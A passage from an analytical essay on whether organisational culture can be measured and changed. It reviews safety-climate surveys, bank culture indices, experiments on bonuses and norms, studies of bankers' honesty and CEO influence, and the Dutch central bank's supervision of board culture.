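If the correlation between culture and later accidents is −0.3, and both follow a bell curve, the best forecast for this plant is 11.2 accidents instead of 10. The range that should contain the true figure 95% of the time moves from 2–18 to roughly 4–19. At a correlation of −0.2, the best forecast is 10.8. The survey is therefore informative, but a bad score changes the forecast much less than a manager who receives one might fear.

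Of every 100 plants with below-average scores, about 60 would have more accidents than the average plant and 40 would have fewer. With a correlation of −0.2, the split would be 56 to 44. An assessor who called every low-scoring plant unsafe would often be wrong, and would also miss many plants that scored well but had more accidents than average.

The survey would still help someone decide where to look first. If an inspector had time to visit 20 of 100 plants, the 20 with the lowest scores would average about 11.7 accidents each, compared with 10 for plants picked at random.

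The assessor also can't use the correlation to decide what score is good enough. The average in the nuclear survey was 5.61 out of 7, but Morrow and colleagues pointed out that nobody has established a threshold for a healthy culture. Raising a plant's score from 4.6 to 5.6 wouldn't necessarily prevent accidents. A plant that is short of money may have both unhappy staff and worn-out pumps, and a campaign to improve attitudes wouldn't fix the pumps. Researchers need experiments to find out whether changing norms changes behaviour.

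### When staff report both culture and accidents

If the same people describe the culture and the outcome, a bad mood may make their answers about both more negative, which creates a correlation even if the two are unrelated. Christian and colleagues checked for this by comparing accidents that staff reported in surveys with accidents in medical and official records. For groups, climate had a correlation of −0.42 with recorded accidents and only −0.21 with those that staff reported. One would expect the reverse if moods had inflated the link, but the −0.21 figure comes from just two results.

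They could not rule out the problem for safe behaviour, such as following procedures. An individual's view of the climate correlated with safe behaviour at +0.49, far more strongly than with accidents, but in 30 of the 31 results workers rated their own behaviour. This matters for banks because Sheedy and Griffin also related culture to behaviour that staff reported in the same survey.

Official injury records can also be unreliable. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit that suggested up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because employees fear punishment or the loss of a bonus. Suppose one factory has 12 injuries in a year and its staff report them all, while another has 24 and its frightened staff report only 8. The second factory has the better record despite its worse culture. Researchers who relied on these records would underestimate how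 well a culture survey predicts injuries, and might even conclude that fear makes a factory safer. If managers persuade staff to report more openly, recorded injuries may also rise while actual injuries fall.

Staff may also give the answers they think their managers want. Suss, Bholat and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying culture and its implications for bank riskiness*, regard this as one reason to distrust culture surveys. Another is that long-serving staff come to see their workplace's habits as normal, so they can mislead a researcher even when they answer honestly. A trader who has only worked on desks where everyone exceeds their limits may report that their own desk takes limits as seriously as any other.

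Staff in the nuclear survey probably rated themselves too favourably. They gave statements about their own responsibility for safety an average of 6.54 out of 7, compared with 5.07 for statements about management's commitment. Scores on the personal statements were almost unrelated to most of the performance measures. Morrow and colleagues attributed the high scores to people's tendency to rate their own attitudes more favourably than those of their colleagues or employer. Questions about what managers do are probably more informative than questions about what respondents believe.

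These problems get worse when the answers have consequences. Most of the studies above used surveys for research, but a bank may link the results to bonuses, and the European Union's code of practice for AI companies treats staff surveys as a sign of a healthy risk culture. A questionnaire that predicted accidents in research may no longer predict them under these conditions.

### Measuring banks without asking their staff

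Sheedy and Griffin developed the Macquarie University Risk Culture Scale for banks and found that colleagues in almost every business unit shared a view of the unit's culture. Their 2014 results link the scores to how staff behaved at the time of the survey, not to later losses. The results support using the scale to describe a business unit but leave open whether it predicts losses.

The Bank of England paper *Organisational culture and bank risk* (2021) tests whether culture predicts later outcomes, but it doesn't use surveys. The researchers scored the culture of 150 British banks and building societies on 20 indicators, using data already available to supervisors. For example, they judged attention to detail by whether a bank sent accurate figures to the Bank of England on time, and integrity partly by how much internal fraud it suffered. Other indicators included customer complaints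 and the mix of ages and genders among senior staff. The researchers scaled each indicator from 0 to 1 and took a simple average.

Suss and colleagues compared this score with each bank's z-score two years later. A z-score measures a bank's distance from insolvency as the number of standard deviations its return on assets would have to fall to wipe out its equity. After controlling for size and balance-sheet features, they found that a culture score one standard deviation higher was associated with 25% less risk. They estimated that a bank with a culture score two standard deviations below average had a 50% higher risk of failure.

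Risky banks might attract reckless people, in which case risk would shape culture. To deal with this, the researchers used an instrumental variable and also compared banks that were similar in other ways. Both methods gave them more confidence that culture affects risk.

A bigger problem is that the culture score includes the bank's risk weights (regulatory estimates of how risky its assets are) compared with those of similar banks, and any extra capital that supervisors had told it to hold. Both partly measure risk, so it would be surprising if the score had no link with risk two years later. Questionnaires that ask how dangerous a job is have a similar problem. A useful test would measure how well the other indicators, such as late paperwork and complaints, predict risk without those two.

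The score costs less to produce than a survey, and a bank can't improve it by telling staff what to answer. But Suss and colleagues warned that banks might manipulate the indicators if they knew supervisors were watching them. For example, a bank could hire three people to submit its figures on time and change nothing else. O'Connor reports in *Efficacy of staff surveys for measuring culture questioned* that Suss and colleagues found no overall improvement in British banks' culture between 2014 and 2020, despite the effort that followed the crisis.

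Nguyen, Nguyen and Sila (2018), in *Does Corporate Culture Affect Bank Risk-Taking?*, used records of individual loans, which are much closer to staff decisions. Banks with aggressively competitive cultures approved more applications, lent to weaker borrowers and attached fewer protective conditions to their loans. They later lost more money on these loans. Banks whose culture emphasised control and safety did the opposite, and the researchers found that differences in business model could not explain the pattern. This is better evidence than a link with a z-score because it shows how the losses might come about. But a competitive culture isn't the same as a poor score on a risk culture survey, so the result doesn't validate any questionnaire.

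### Why a dozen companies are too few

A researcher validating a culture survey for a new industry may have very few companies to study. With 12 companies, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.58 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. That is much stronger than the correlations found in research on injuries or nuclear plants.

If the true correlation were −0.3, a study of 12 companies would have only about a 15% chance of detecting it. If the study did detect it, the reported correlation would be −0.58 or stronger, nearly double the true value or more. If the study found a correlation of exactly −0.3, the data would be consistent with anything from −0.75 to +0.33. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.3 would require about 85 companies, and a true correlation of −0.2 would require almost 200.

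Morrow and colleagues describe a study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations. Those with better safety climates had fewer accidents, as expected, but none of the correlations across installations was statistically significant, so the study could not show whether the survey worked.

Only twelve AI companies had published a safety framework by December 2025, so a study that compared all of them would also have a small sample. Surveying 1,000 people at each company instead of 50 would make the 12 scores more precise, but there would still be only 12 outcomes to compare them with. A researcher could instead compare teams within companies, as Sheedy and Griffin did with business units. That requires an outcome for each team, such as how often it skipped a required test. A scale that distinguishes careful teams from careless ones also may not do the same for companies.

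The outcomes that matter most are also too rare to test the surveys against. If each of the 12 companies had a 1% chance of a disaster every year, there would be about one disaster every eight years. The correlation between survey scores and disasters over that period would depend entirely on which company had the disaster. By the time enough disasters had happened to study, the companies' staff and technology would have changed several times.

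Investigators often find a poor culture after a disaster. Morrow and colleagues list several cases, including the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident. But nobody carries out similar investigations at companies that had equally poor cultures and no accident, so it is impossible to tell from these investigations how much a poor culture raises the risk.

Researchers therefore count smaller events, such as reactor shutdowns, and assume that the same weaknesses cause both small and large failures. That may be reasonable for a nuclear plant, where a major accident usually requires several smaller failures to coincide. The assumption is less reliable for a bank, which can build up tail risk for years while recording no small losses and maintaining a high z-score, which indicates a low risk of insolvency.

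## Do pay and workplace norms change what people do?

An experiment can come closer than a survey to showing whether changing norms would change behaviour. If researchers randomly assign who works for a bonus and who hears that colleagues take risk seriously, careful people should be about equally common in each group. Any large difference in behaviour between the groups then probably comes from the pay or the norms.

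### Sixty deals and a loss limit

In *Incentives and culture in risk compliance*, Sheedy, Zhang and Tam (2019) varied both pay and norms in an experiment with 269 Australian finance professionals. Participants had an hour to consider up to 60 investment deals, each requiring simple work with a calculator. A risk policy banned any deal whose possible loss exceeded a set limit, however profitable the deal looked. According to PFL Research's *Profit-first culture study*, 20 of the 60 deals were over the limit. Participants knew that the researchers would check 20% of their deals and penalise any breaches they found.

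Some participants received a fixed payment. The others received cash that rose with the expected profit from their deals, minus any penalties. Suppose, hypothetically, that a forbidden deal adds $2 to the earnings of someone paid for profit and nothing to the earnings of someone on a fixed payment. If the chance of a check is one in five, the person paid for profit gains on average by breaking the rule as long as the penalty is less than $10.

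The researchers described each workplace in a short paragraph with a picture, which participants saw at the start and again at intervals. In the profit-focused version, which the researchers quoted in an article for The Conversation, the manager talks often about the budget and rarely about the risk policy, top performers get away with breaches, and risk managers have low status. This closely resembles the UBS desk. In the risk-focused version, managers and co-workers give priority to managing risk. A third group read neither description.

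Fixed pay increased the share of people who complied by as much as 25.1 percentage points compared with profit-linked pay. A risk-focused workplace increased it by 16.3 points compared with a profit-focused one. *Submission to APRA's Consultation* (2019), written for Australia's banking supervisor by a member of the Macquarie University team, specifies that the first figure is for consistent compliance, adjusted for differences such as age, gender and personality. People on fixed pay also made as many investments within the limit as those on profit-linked pay, so linking pay to profit produced no extra useful work.

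### Comparing pay with norms

The experiment shows that workplace norms have an effect separate from pay. People on profit-linked pay could earn more by breaking the limit, but they were more likely to respect it when their colleagues were described as focused on risk. Nobody had both fixed pay and a risk-focused workplace, so the experiment can't show whether good norms add anything once a firm stops linking pay to profit.

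Pay had the larger effect, and pay is a formal arrangement that a board can change without first changing what anyone believes. This supports the view that culture results from structure, especially as some of the effect of pay seemed to come through norms. Tam (2017), a thesis on the same experiment, found that participants' perceptions of compliance helped explain why profit-linked pay reduced compliance. The researchers suggested that staff treat a profit bonus as a signal of what the firm really wants. However, participants described their perceptions after the task, and those who had just broken the limit may have been inclined to think others would too.

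The nine-point gap between the effects of pay and norms could easily be chance, since each of the five groups had only about 54 people if they were equal in size. The results therefore don't show that pay matters about one and a half times as much as norms. The two treatments also differed in strength, because participants received real money but only read about their manager. A real manager who excuses breaches every week might have much more influence than a paragraph. On the other hand, the paragraph's aim was fairly obvious, and some participants may have just done what they thought was expected.

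Everyone in the experiment also faced a chance of being checked, so it doesn't test the boldest claim about culture, that good norms could replace checking.

Some people on fixed pay broke the limit even though they gained nothing by it. People who had worked in finance for longer complied more often, and personal attitudes to risk management mattered too. Compliance also improved when participants had fewer calculations to do, according to *Are profit-based incentives compatible with a risk culture?* (2017), a release from FINSIA, the professional body that helped to recruit them. FINSIA suggested that tired people are less able to resist temptation. If so, a bank could improve compliance a little by automating some of the arithmetic, without changing its culture or its bonuses.

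### Bonuses that reward compliance

A bank that wants to keep bonuses might make them depend on compliance as well as profit. Sheedy, Zhang and Steffan (2022), in *Scorecards, gateways and rankings*, tested this on 318 finance professionals. Under a balanced scorecard, compliance counts towards the bonus alongside the number of deals. Under a gateway, people must meet a compliance standard before they can receive a bonus. Compliance was lower under both schemes than under fixed pay. Investor Daily's *Balanced scorecard remuneration not appropriate for industry* gives the rates as 75% for fixed pay, 62% for the scorecard and 51% for the gateway.

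The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom had predicted this kind of result in 1991. When some parts of a job are hard to measure, a bonus draws effort towards the parts that are easy to measure. The experiment measured deals precisely and compliance imperfectly, as banks normally do. Customer satisfaction is an even worse measure. The Macquarie submission cites a study by Australia's securities regulator in which 86% of consumers thought the financial advice they had received was good, while the regulator's assessors gave that rating to 3% of the advice they reviewed.

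Performance pay can improve decisions about risk if it rewards the right result. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2013) paid commercial bank loan officers to assess loan applications under different schemes. An earlier version, Cole (2011), describes 14,675 decisions on real applications. One scheme rewarded officers for each loan they made, another paid them only if the loan performed well, and the most demanding also penalised them for defaults. Officers with strong incentives of this last type screened applicants more carefully and lent more profitably. Such penalties may work less well for breaches, which may never come to light if nobody checks, than for defaults, which are hard to hide for long.

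Deferring the pay weakened the benefit. This raises doubts about Dudley's plan to defer senior bankers' pay, although he mainly wanted to deter misconduct that takes years to emerge, which the loan experiment did not test. In a separate experiment, summarised in the Macquarie submission, people took less financial risk if they faced malus, the cancellation of a bonus after a bad result. According to the submission, as of 2019 nobody had studied whether malus deters staff from mistreating customers.

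### Bankers and the coin toss

Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal tried to isolate the effect of banking norms without changing anyone's pay. In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014), they recruited 128 employees of a large international bank. They asked a random half about their jobs, including which bank they worked for, and the rest about their leisure time. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results. Each winning toss was worth $20 if the person did at least as well as a randomly chosen colleague.

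Nobody could tell whether a particular banker had lied, but honest people should win about half their tosses on average. In *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us*, Collins (2022) writes that bankers who had answered questions about leisure reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, which is consistent with honesty. Those who had answered questions about work reported winning 58.2%. If the second group actually won half their tosses, they reported about one in six of their losses as wins.

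The researchers concluded that the bank's business culture favoured dishonesty. They got a similar but statistically weaker result with 80 employees of other banks. Reminding people in other industries of their work did not make them less honest. But as Collins pointed out, those people reported winning 59.8% of the time after the leisure questions and 55.8% after the work questions. The bankers who had thought about work were therefore no less honest than people in other industries who had thought about leisure. The bankers who had thought about leisure were unusual in hardly cheating at all.

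In *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (2019), Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo repeated the experiment with 1,282 participants, including 768 bankers. Ritter (2019), in *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest*, reports that 620 of the bankers worked for a large commercial bank in the Asia Pacific region and 148 for a medium-sized one in the Middle East. Questions about work had no statistically significant effect on the honesty of either group.

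Cohn and colleagues replied that the new study had tested commercial banks, whereas the bank in their own study traded, managed investments and had been involved in several legal disputes over its business practices. They also thought that banks with a history of misconduct would have been less likely to take part after the publicity in 2014, and about a third of the new participants had heard of the original study. Rahwan's team had raised the problem of selection themselves. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019), they approached 27 institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed to take part.

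The reply is reasonable as a defence of the finding about one bank, but it limits what anyone can conclude from that finding. The University of Zurich (2014) had cautioned in its summary of the original study that the results did not establish a dishonest culture across the industry. Collins dismissed the original result as noise. The replication is six times as large and should count for more on whether bankers in general cheat when they think about work. But it cannot settle whether employees of a badly run investment bank cheat, because such a bank can refuse to take part.

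Related experiments don't suggest that thinking about finance generally makes people behave worse. Huber and Huber (2020) found in *Bad bankers no more?* that 415 finance professionals were more honest when the instructions described a financial situation than when they described an abstract one. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal later found that reminding employees of several banks of their profession made them take significantly less risk in an investment task with real money. If their professional norms encouraged recklessness, the reminder should have made them take more risk.

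### From an hour in the laboratory to years in a firm

Laboratory experiments leave out most of what teaches people a firm's norms, such as promotions and years under the same manager. Answering a few questions about one's employer is a very weak substitute, so a coin-toss experiment that finds no effect provides little evidence about behaviour at a bank. Sheedy and colleagues described their workplaces in more detail, but their participants still had no career at stake. It is also easier to work hard without a bonus for an hour than for a year, so the finding that fixed pay did not reduce productivity may not hold over longer periods.

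Random assignment also leaves out the effect of pay on who chooses to work at a bank. A bank that pays large profit bonuses will probably attract people who want them, and those people then help to set its norms. The effect of pay could therefore be larger in a real bank than in the laboratory.

Since 2015, Dutch law has required everyone who works in the financial sector to swear an oath that includes putting customers' interests first. In *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, Weitzel and Kirchler (2022) ran an experiment that sent trained mystery shoppers to 201 branches of two large banks. Each shopper posed as a customer who wanted to buy a car for €8,000 and had €12,000 in savings. A Dutch institute for household finance recommended keeping €3,800 in reserve, which left enough to buy the car without a loan.

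Even so, 46.3% of advisers favoured the loan. The law already banned commissions, but selling loans could still help advisers meet performance targets and advance their careers. When the shopper began by asking about the purpose of the banker's oath, the proportion fell to 29.9%. Asking how the bank protected its customers' interests, without mentioning the oath, had no such effect. Dutch experts in financial regulation and policy had expected both questions to lower the proportion.

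The study tests a reminder of the oath rather than the oath itself, because every adviser was supposed to have sworn it. Dutch researchers had earlier found that two-thirds of financial staff who took the oath did not feel bound by it, according to DutchNews' *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016). A customer's question about the oath may have reminded advisers of a promise they meant to keep. But staff who break the oath can face disciplinary proceedings, and a customer who asks about it may seem likely to complain, so the advisers may instead have been responding to a formal control.

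Ethics training has had mixed results. Weitzel and Kirchler cite an earlier study of a Dutch bank, which also used mystery shoppers and found that a training programme had no detectable effect on advice. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, studied the records of American investment advisers. In 2010 the qualifying exam began to give less space to rules and ethics and more to technical material. Among advisers with the same employer, in the same place and year, those who had passed the version with more on rules and ethics were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct.

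The researchers thought the exam had changed what advisers considered acceptable, as well as which rules they knew. If they are right, a formal requirement, in this case a compulsory exam, influenced personal norms for years. But advisers were not randomly assigned to an exam. Those who took the older version had also entered the profession earlier, which may explain part of the difference.

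## Do leaders set how much risk an organisation takes?

The finance professionals in Sheedy and colleagues' experiment only read about their manager. Real managers hire, promote and pay people, and a chief executive also makes decisions for the whole company. John Reed of Citicorp said he would once have explained a bank by its capital, history and name, but had come to believe that "it's about the guy at the top". *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003), the best-known attempt to test this belief, opens with his remark.

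### What a leader could change

"Tone from the top", one of the FSB's four indicators, can refer to several things. A bank's chief executive might give speeches about respecting limits, turn down a profitable deal because it exceeds the bank's risk appetite, appoint a stubborn risk officer, or refuse a bonus to a trader who broke a limit. Evidence that chief executives affect how much risk a bank takes therefore doesn't show that their speeches have an effect.

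Chief executives can also change a bank's risk without influencing anyone's attitudes. If a chief executive borrows $10 billion to buy a competitor, the bank becomes riskier even if every trader is as careful as before. Where executives focus their attention may matter too. Dessein and Santos argue in *Managerial Style and Attention* that in complex environments managers use their limited attention in ways that magnify small differences in expertise. A former trader who runs a bank might watch the trading desks closely and miss a problem with its mortgages.

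Leaders set the level of risk if the same bank, in the same year, would have taken a noticeably different amount of risk under someone else. This is hard to test because boards choose leaders for a reason. Bertrand and Schoar described two possibilities. A manager may impose a personal style on a company, especially if the board is weak. Or the board may decide that the company should expand and look for a manager who likes expanding to carry out that decision.

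A bank's risk can also affect who leads it. Srivastav, Keasey and colleagues found that large banks were more likely to force out their chief executive when they had more tail risk specific to the bank, rather than shared with the whole market. If such a bank becomes safer under its next chief executive, the board's concern about risk may explain the improvement better than the new leader's character.

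### Managers who changed companies

Bertrand and Schoar followed just over 500 top managers who had each worked for at least three years at two or more large American companies. Their data covered about 600 companies between 1969 and 1999. They first used each company's usual habits, the year and its financial circumstances to explain its decisions, then checked whether knowing which managers were in charge explained any more. The table gives the percentage of the variation in each policy that they could explain.

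| Policy | Without managers | Adding chief executives | Adding other top managers too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of acquisitions | 25 | 28 | 36 |
| Leverage | 39 | 39 | 41 |
| Profits relative to interest payments | 31 | 31 | 41 |
| Cash holdings | 77 | 78 | 80 |
| Dividends relative to earnings | 65 | 71 | 72 |

Managers seemed to matter, but chief executives did not help explain leverage, the policy in the table most obviously connected to risk. Finance chiefs had the strongest link with how comfortably a company could pay its interest. Division heads and chief operating officers accounted for most of the improvement in explaining acquisitions.

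Managers also seemed to take their habits with them. If a manager's first company had 10 percentage points more leverage than expected, the second tended to have about 4 points more. This link was almost absent in the three years before the manager joined the second company. That suggests boards were not simply hiring managers to continue changes already under way, although a board could have planned a change and waited for the right person before starting it. Bertrand and Schoar did not claim to measure the effect of assigning managers to companies at random, and they excluded banks and insurers.

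*The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* (Schoar, Yeung and Zuo, 2020) applied the same method to a more direct measure of risk. A company's beta is how strongly its shares move with the market, so if the market falls by 10%, the shares of a company with a beta of 1.2 tend to fall by about 12%. When managers were ranked from lowest to highest by their estimated effect on beta, a manager a quarter of the way up was associated with a beta 0.20 lower than otherwise expected, and one three-quarters of the way up with a beta 0.16 higher. The differences were larger in small companies and in those without an independent board, where managers probably have more freedom.

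Bertrand and Schoar's method may be unreliable. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, tried to repeat the study and mostly found weaker effects. When they randomly assigned managers to companies where the managers had never worked, the invented careers explained company policies about as well as the real ones did. This can happen because measures of a company's policies tend to stay high or low for several years, so almost any block of years will look distinctive, whoever was in charge. Jarosiewicz and Ross concluded that much of the apparent influence of managers may be a statistical artefact.

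### Chief executives with boats and expensive cars

Another approach is to compare leaders' personal characteristics with the risks their companies take. Bushman, Davidson and colleagues did this in *Bank CEO Materialism* (2017) for 445 chief executives of 284 American financial firms between 1992 and 2013. They used licensed private investigators and property records to find out what the executives owned. About 60% counted as materialistic, which meant owning a car that had cost more than $75,000, a boat longer than 25 feet, or a home worth more than twice the typical price near the firm's headquarters.

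The measure is crude, but it doesn't just identify the richest executives. Those classed as materialistic had an average wealth of about $74 million, compared with $164 million for the others. To check whether materialism was a stable trait, the researchers looked at executives who bought their first luxury item while in office, and found no significant difference in results before and after the purchase.

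Bushman and colleagues used Ellul and Yerramilli's index to measure the strength of each bank's risk department. The index was 0.14 lower, or 43% of a standard deviation, at banks with materialistic chief executives, after allowing for differences in business and in the chief executive's pay incentives. Tail risk at these banks was about 0.2 percentage points higher, and 0.8 points higher in 2007 and 2008. The banks also gained more on their best trading days, so their shareholders may have been content with the extra risk.

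When the index and the chief executive's materialism were considered together, only materialism still predicted tail risk. This complicates the case for independent risk functions, because some of the apparent benefit of a powerful risk officer may come from the kind of chief executive who tolerates one.

In the same study, share dealing by other senior executives during the government bailout of 2008 and 2009 predicted their bank's later share returns only if the chief executive was materialistic. This suggests that executives at these banks were trading on private information. They may have learned from the chief executive that such behaviour was acceptable, or the bank may have monitored them less.

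The most useful comparison is of the same bank before and after a change of chief executive. The index rose after a non-materialistic chief executive replaced a materialistic one. It fell after the opposite change, although the evidence for this was weaker, and did not change significantly when the new chief executive was of the same type. The researchers found no trend in the index before the switches, so it began to move only once the new person was in office.

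The board may still have wanted the change. The successor was of a different type after 53% of forced departures, compared with 33% of routine ones, which suggests that some boards were looking for a different kind of leader. Bushman and colleagues acknowledged this and would have liked to study banks whose chief executive had died, but there were too few.

They also suggested that a bank's appetite for risk lasts partly because the bank keeps appointing similar people. That would fit what Fahlenbrach and colleagues found: banks with a new chief executive repeated their poor performance of 1998 about as much as banks that had kept theirs. If the suggestion is right, the lasting influence is whatever guides the bank's appointments, which also partly determines who becomes chief executive.

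### Childhood disasters

*What doesn't kill you will only make you more risk-loving* (Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau, 2017) compared chief executives by the natural disasters they had lived through when young, which their companies could not have influenced. Those who had experienced fatal disasters without extremely bad consequences led companies that behaved more aggressively, for example in their borrowing and acquisitions. Those who had experienced disasters with extremely bad consequences led more cautious companies. According to Lundquist College's *Building the Risk-Loving CEO*, the sample came from the S&P 1500, a list of large, medium-sized and some smaller American companies.

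This rules out the possibility that working at a risky company had made the executives bold, but boards may still have selected for boldness, since a board can hire a bold leader without knowing where the boldness came from. Bernile and colleagues advised boards to consider candidates' early experiences when judging whether they suit the company. If boards did so, bold people would end up running companies that had already decided to take risks, and the same pattern would appear even if leaders had no influence on risk.

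### When the board did not choose the departure

In *Managers with and without Style*, Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) tried to rule out the influence of the board's motives by studying chief executives who left for reasons unrelated to the company's policies. A summary of an earlier version, *Managers Who Lack Style* (Small, 2011), reports that the sample covered 8,615 companies between 1990 and 2007, and that the executives left because of death, poor health or, in part of the analysis, natural retirement. If leaders impose personal styles, a company that loses its leader unexpectedly should change its policies more than companies normally do. One successor might borrow more and another less, so the researchers measured how much policies varied as well as the average change.

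Fee and colleagues found no unusual variation in company policies after departures that the board had not chosen. In the earlier version of their paper, leverage, investment, asset growth and profitability showed no significant abnormal change after these departures. Policies did change by unusually large amounts after departures that the board may have chosen. Fee and colleagues also found no sign that managers took their styles from one employer to the next, which contradicts Bertrand and Schoar.

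These results are strong evidence against the idea that a chief executive's personality alone sets a company's risk, but they don't imply that any competent person would do. The changes after board-chosen departures were larger at companies that probably had more candidates to choose from. Fee and colleagues took this as a sign that leaders do have effects and that boards anticipate them. A board that wants to halve a bank's trading business may need someone willing to confront the traders, even though the idea came from the board.

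A larger study of deaths attributes more influence to leaders. In *Good and Bad CEOs* (2023, revised in 2026), Jenter, Matveyev and Roth identified 449 chief executives of listed American companies who died between 1980 and 2012, compared with only 109 deaths in the study by Fee and colleagues. Fee and colleagues also combined sudden deaths with those that followed an illness, during which a company may already have changed. Jenter and colleagues analysed the 152 sudden deaths separately.

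Average company performance did not change after a chief executive died suddenly. But some companies did much better afterwards and others much worse, and performance varied more than at similar companies whose chief executive had not died. Shareholders seemed to anticipate which companies would do better and which worse. In a tenth of cases the share price fell by at least 13% around the announcement, and in another tenth it rose by at least 11%. The third of companies with the worst share price reactions were 8.5 percentage points more likely to fail within three years than similar companies, and the third with the best reactions were 5.7 points less likely.

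This is good evidence that individual chief executives matter to a company's survival, but a company can fail because its new leader is incompetent rather than reckless. Changes in cash holdings, dividends and sales growth also varied more than usual after sudden deaths. Changes in leverage did not vary statistically significantly more than usual, so the larger study gives little reason to reject Fee and colleagues' conclusion about borrowing.

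### Coaching supervisors to talk about safety

Researchers can randomly choose which factory supervisors receive coaching, although they cannot randomly assign chief executives to banks. Dov Zohar, a psychologist at the Technion in Israel, ran several trials in which supervisors learned how often they talked to their workers about safety.

In the earliest of these, *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, Zohar (2002) repeatedly asked workers about their recent dealings with their line supervisor. Supervisors received weekly feedback on how many of these exchanges concerned safety, which indicated whether they gave it priority over speed and schedules. Their section managers received the same figures and used them to tell supervisors that safety was important. Supervisors who received feedback began to discuss safety more often, and their groups had fewer minor injuries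 and used earplugs more. Supervisors in the comparison groups behaved as before. *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (Zohar and Luria, 2003) describes three interventions that also aimed to change how supervisors monitored and rewarded safe work.

A later trial concentrated on what supervisors said. Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, randomly assigned supervisors to two individual feedback sessions or none. According to Zohar (2014), the trial took place in a heavy manufacturing plant with 364 workers, in 14 paired work groups. Researchers telephoned workers for about five minutes and used a checklist to record the messages in their latest conversation with the supervisor. Telling someone to take a break if tired counted as a safety message, and insisting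 that a job finish on time as a speed message. Each supervisor's feedback combined reports from seven to nine workers.

Two months after the intervention, safety climate and scores from separate safety audits had improved in the coached groups but not in the others. Workers' own reports of safe behaviour changed in both sets of groups, so the coaching cannot fully explain that change. The audits are more convincing because they did not depend on what workers thought of their supervisor.

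The trials show that a supervisor's ordinary conversation can change how people work, even if the rules stay the same. But the method also involves a good deal of structure, because someone measures what supervisors say and reports it to them. In the 2002 trial, their managers saw the figures too. This monitoring resembles what Simons called a diagnostic control. Supervisors may have changed because they came to care more about safety, or because their managers were monitoring them.

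Other teams have since tried similar methods. In *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn (2018) listed eight earlier studies of attempts to improve safety climate or related behaviour, five of them by researchers other than Zohar and his co-authors. They criticised this research for concentrating on how supervisors deal with employees, and tested a broader programme themselves. Their list doesn't show how often the method works, and all of this work concerns safety rather than financial risk.

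### The chief executive or the immediate manager

The evidence that immediate managers influence behaviour is better than the evidence about chief executives, because it includes randomised trials. *Multilevel model of safety climate* (Zohar and Luria, 2005) also compared the two levels directly. Workers' views of the company's commitment to safety tended to match their views of their own group's, but their views of the company affected how safely they worked only through their views of the group. Groups within the same company also differed, because supervisors had some discretion over how they applied its policies.

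Banks seem to be similar. Sheedy and Griffin found that most of the variation in risk culture lay between units, including units of the same bank. A chief executive's speeches reach every unit, so they probably don't explain differences within a bank. At UBS, Kweku Adoboli's manager in New York congratulated him on a profitable breach. The FSB's remark about the importance of "tone in the middle" is therefore better supported than the attention paid to chief executives would suggest.

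Senior leaders still matter. Zohar's section managers were part of the 2002 intervention, and supervisors might have ignored the feedback if their own managers had cared only about output. A chief executive also influences who becomes a middle manager and what middle managers earn bonuses for. If the company's climate affects behaviour only through the group's climate, a chief executive can still change behaviour, but has to do it through managers.

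The two levels also control different kinds of risk. A desk manager can decide whether to accept a $60 million position when the limit is $50 million. Only the chief executive and the board can decide to double the bank's holdings of mortgage securities. That decision could cause the bank to fail even if every trader stayed within their limits. Findings about earplugs and minor injuries are weak evidence about decisions of this size.

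### What the stronger claim would need

To show that chief executives set a bank's risk, researchers would need many banks that lost their leader for reasons unrelated to risk, and measurements of the successors' attitudes to risk from before they took over. If leaders matter, banks that got a cautious successor should become safer than banks that got a bold one, even though none of the boards had been planning a change. Such cases are rare. Jenter and colleagues found fewer than five sudden deaths of chief executives a year among all listed American companies, only some of which would have been banks.

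A new chief executive who sells the trading division will reduce tail risk without changing any trader's habits, so a fall in risk under a new leader isn't enough to show that culture changed. To attribute the fall to the tone a leader sets, researchers would have to look at conduct that the leader doesn't decide directly, such as how often desks break their limits and whether anyone reports it. They would also have to show that this conduct changed while bonuses and limits stayed the same, because otherwise the leader may have influenced staff mainly by changing the formal controls.

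A bank could test the claim about immediate managers much sooner. It might choose 40 of its 80 trading desks at random, give their managers regular feedback on how they respond to breaches, and compare the number of breaches on those desks with the number on the other 40 over the following year. The bank's systems would have to count the breaches automatically, because managers who discuss limits more often may also persuade traders to report more breaches.

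## Can a regulator assess and correct a culture?

A supervisor can observe how a bank's chief executive runs a meeting. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, began doing this around 2010, and its *Supervision of governance, behaviour and culture* describes it as current practice. DNB staff read a board's minutes, interview its members, sit in on a meeting, and then tell the directors what is wrong with the way they work together. The staff hope to find bad habits before they cost the bank money.

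### How the Dutch central bank assesses a board

DNB first recruited four organisational psychologists, two change-management specialists and two lawyers for this work, according to an independent study by Conley, Williams and colleagues (2019), *Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?* The method comes from DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, a handbook for other supervisors, which adapts Schein's three levels of culture into an iceberg. Behaviour is above the water, how group members deal with one another is just below it, and their beliefs are at the bottom.

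DNB chooses institutions that seem risky rather than examining all of them in turn. A scandal, a change of directors or a request from DNB's regular supervisors may prompt an examination. One medium-sized institution kept breaking rules despite a fine and a clearer place for risk management in its structure. Its supervisors felt they couldn't grasp something about people's behaviour, so they asked the specialists for help.

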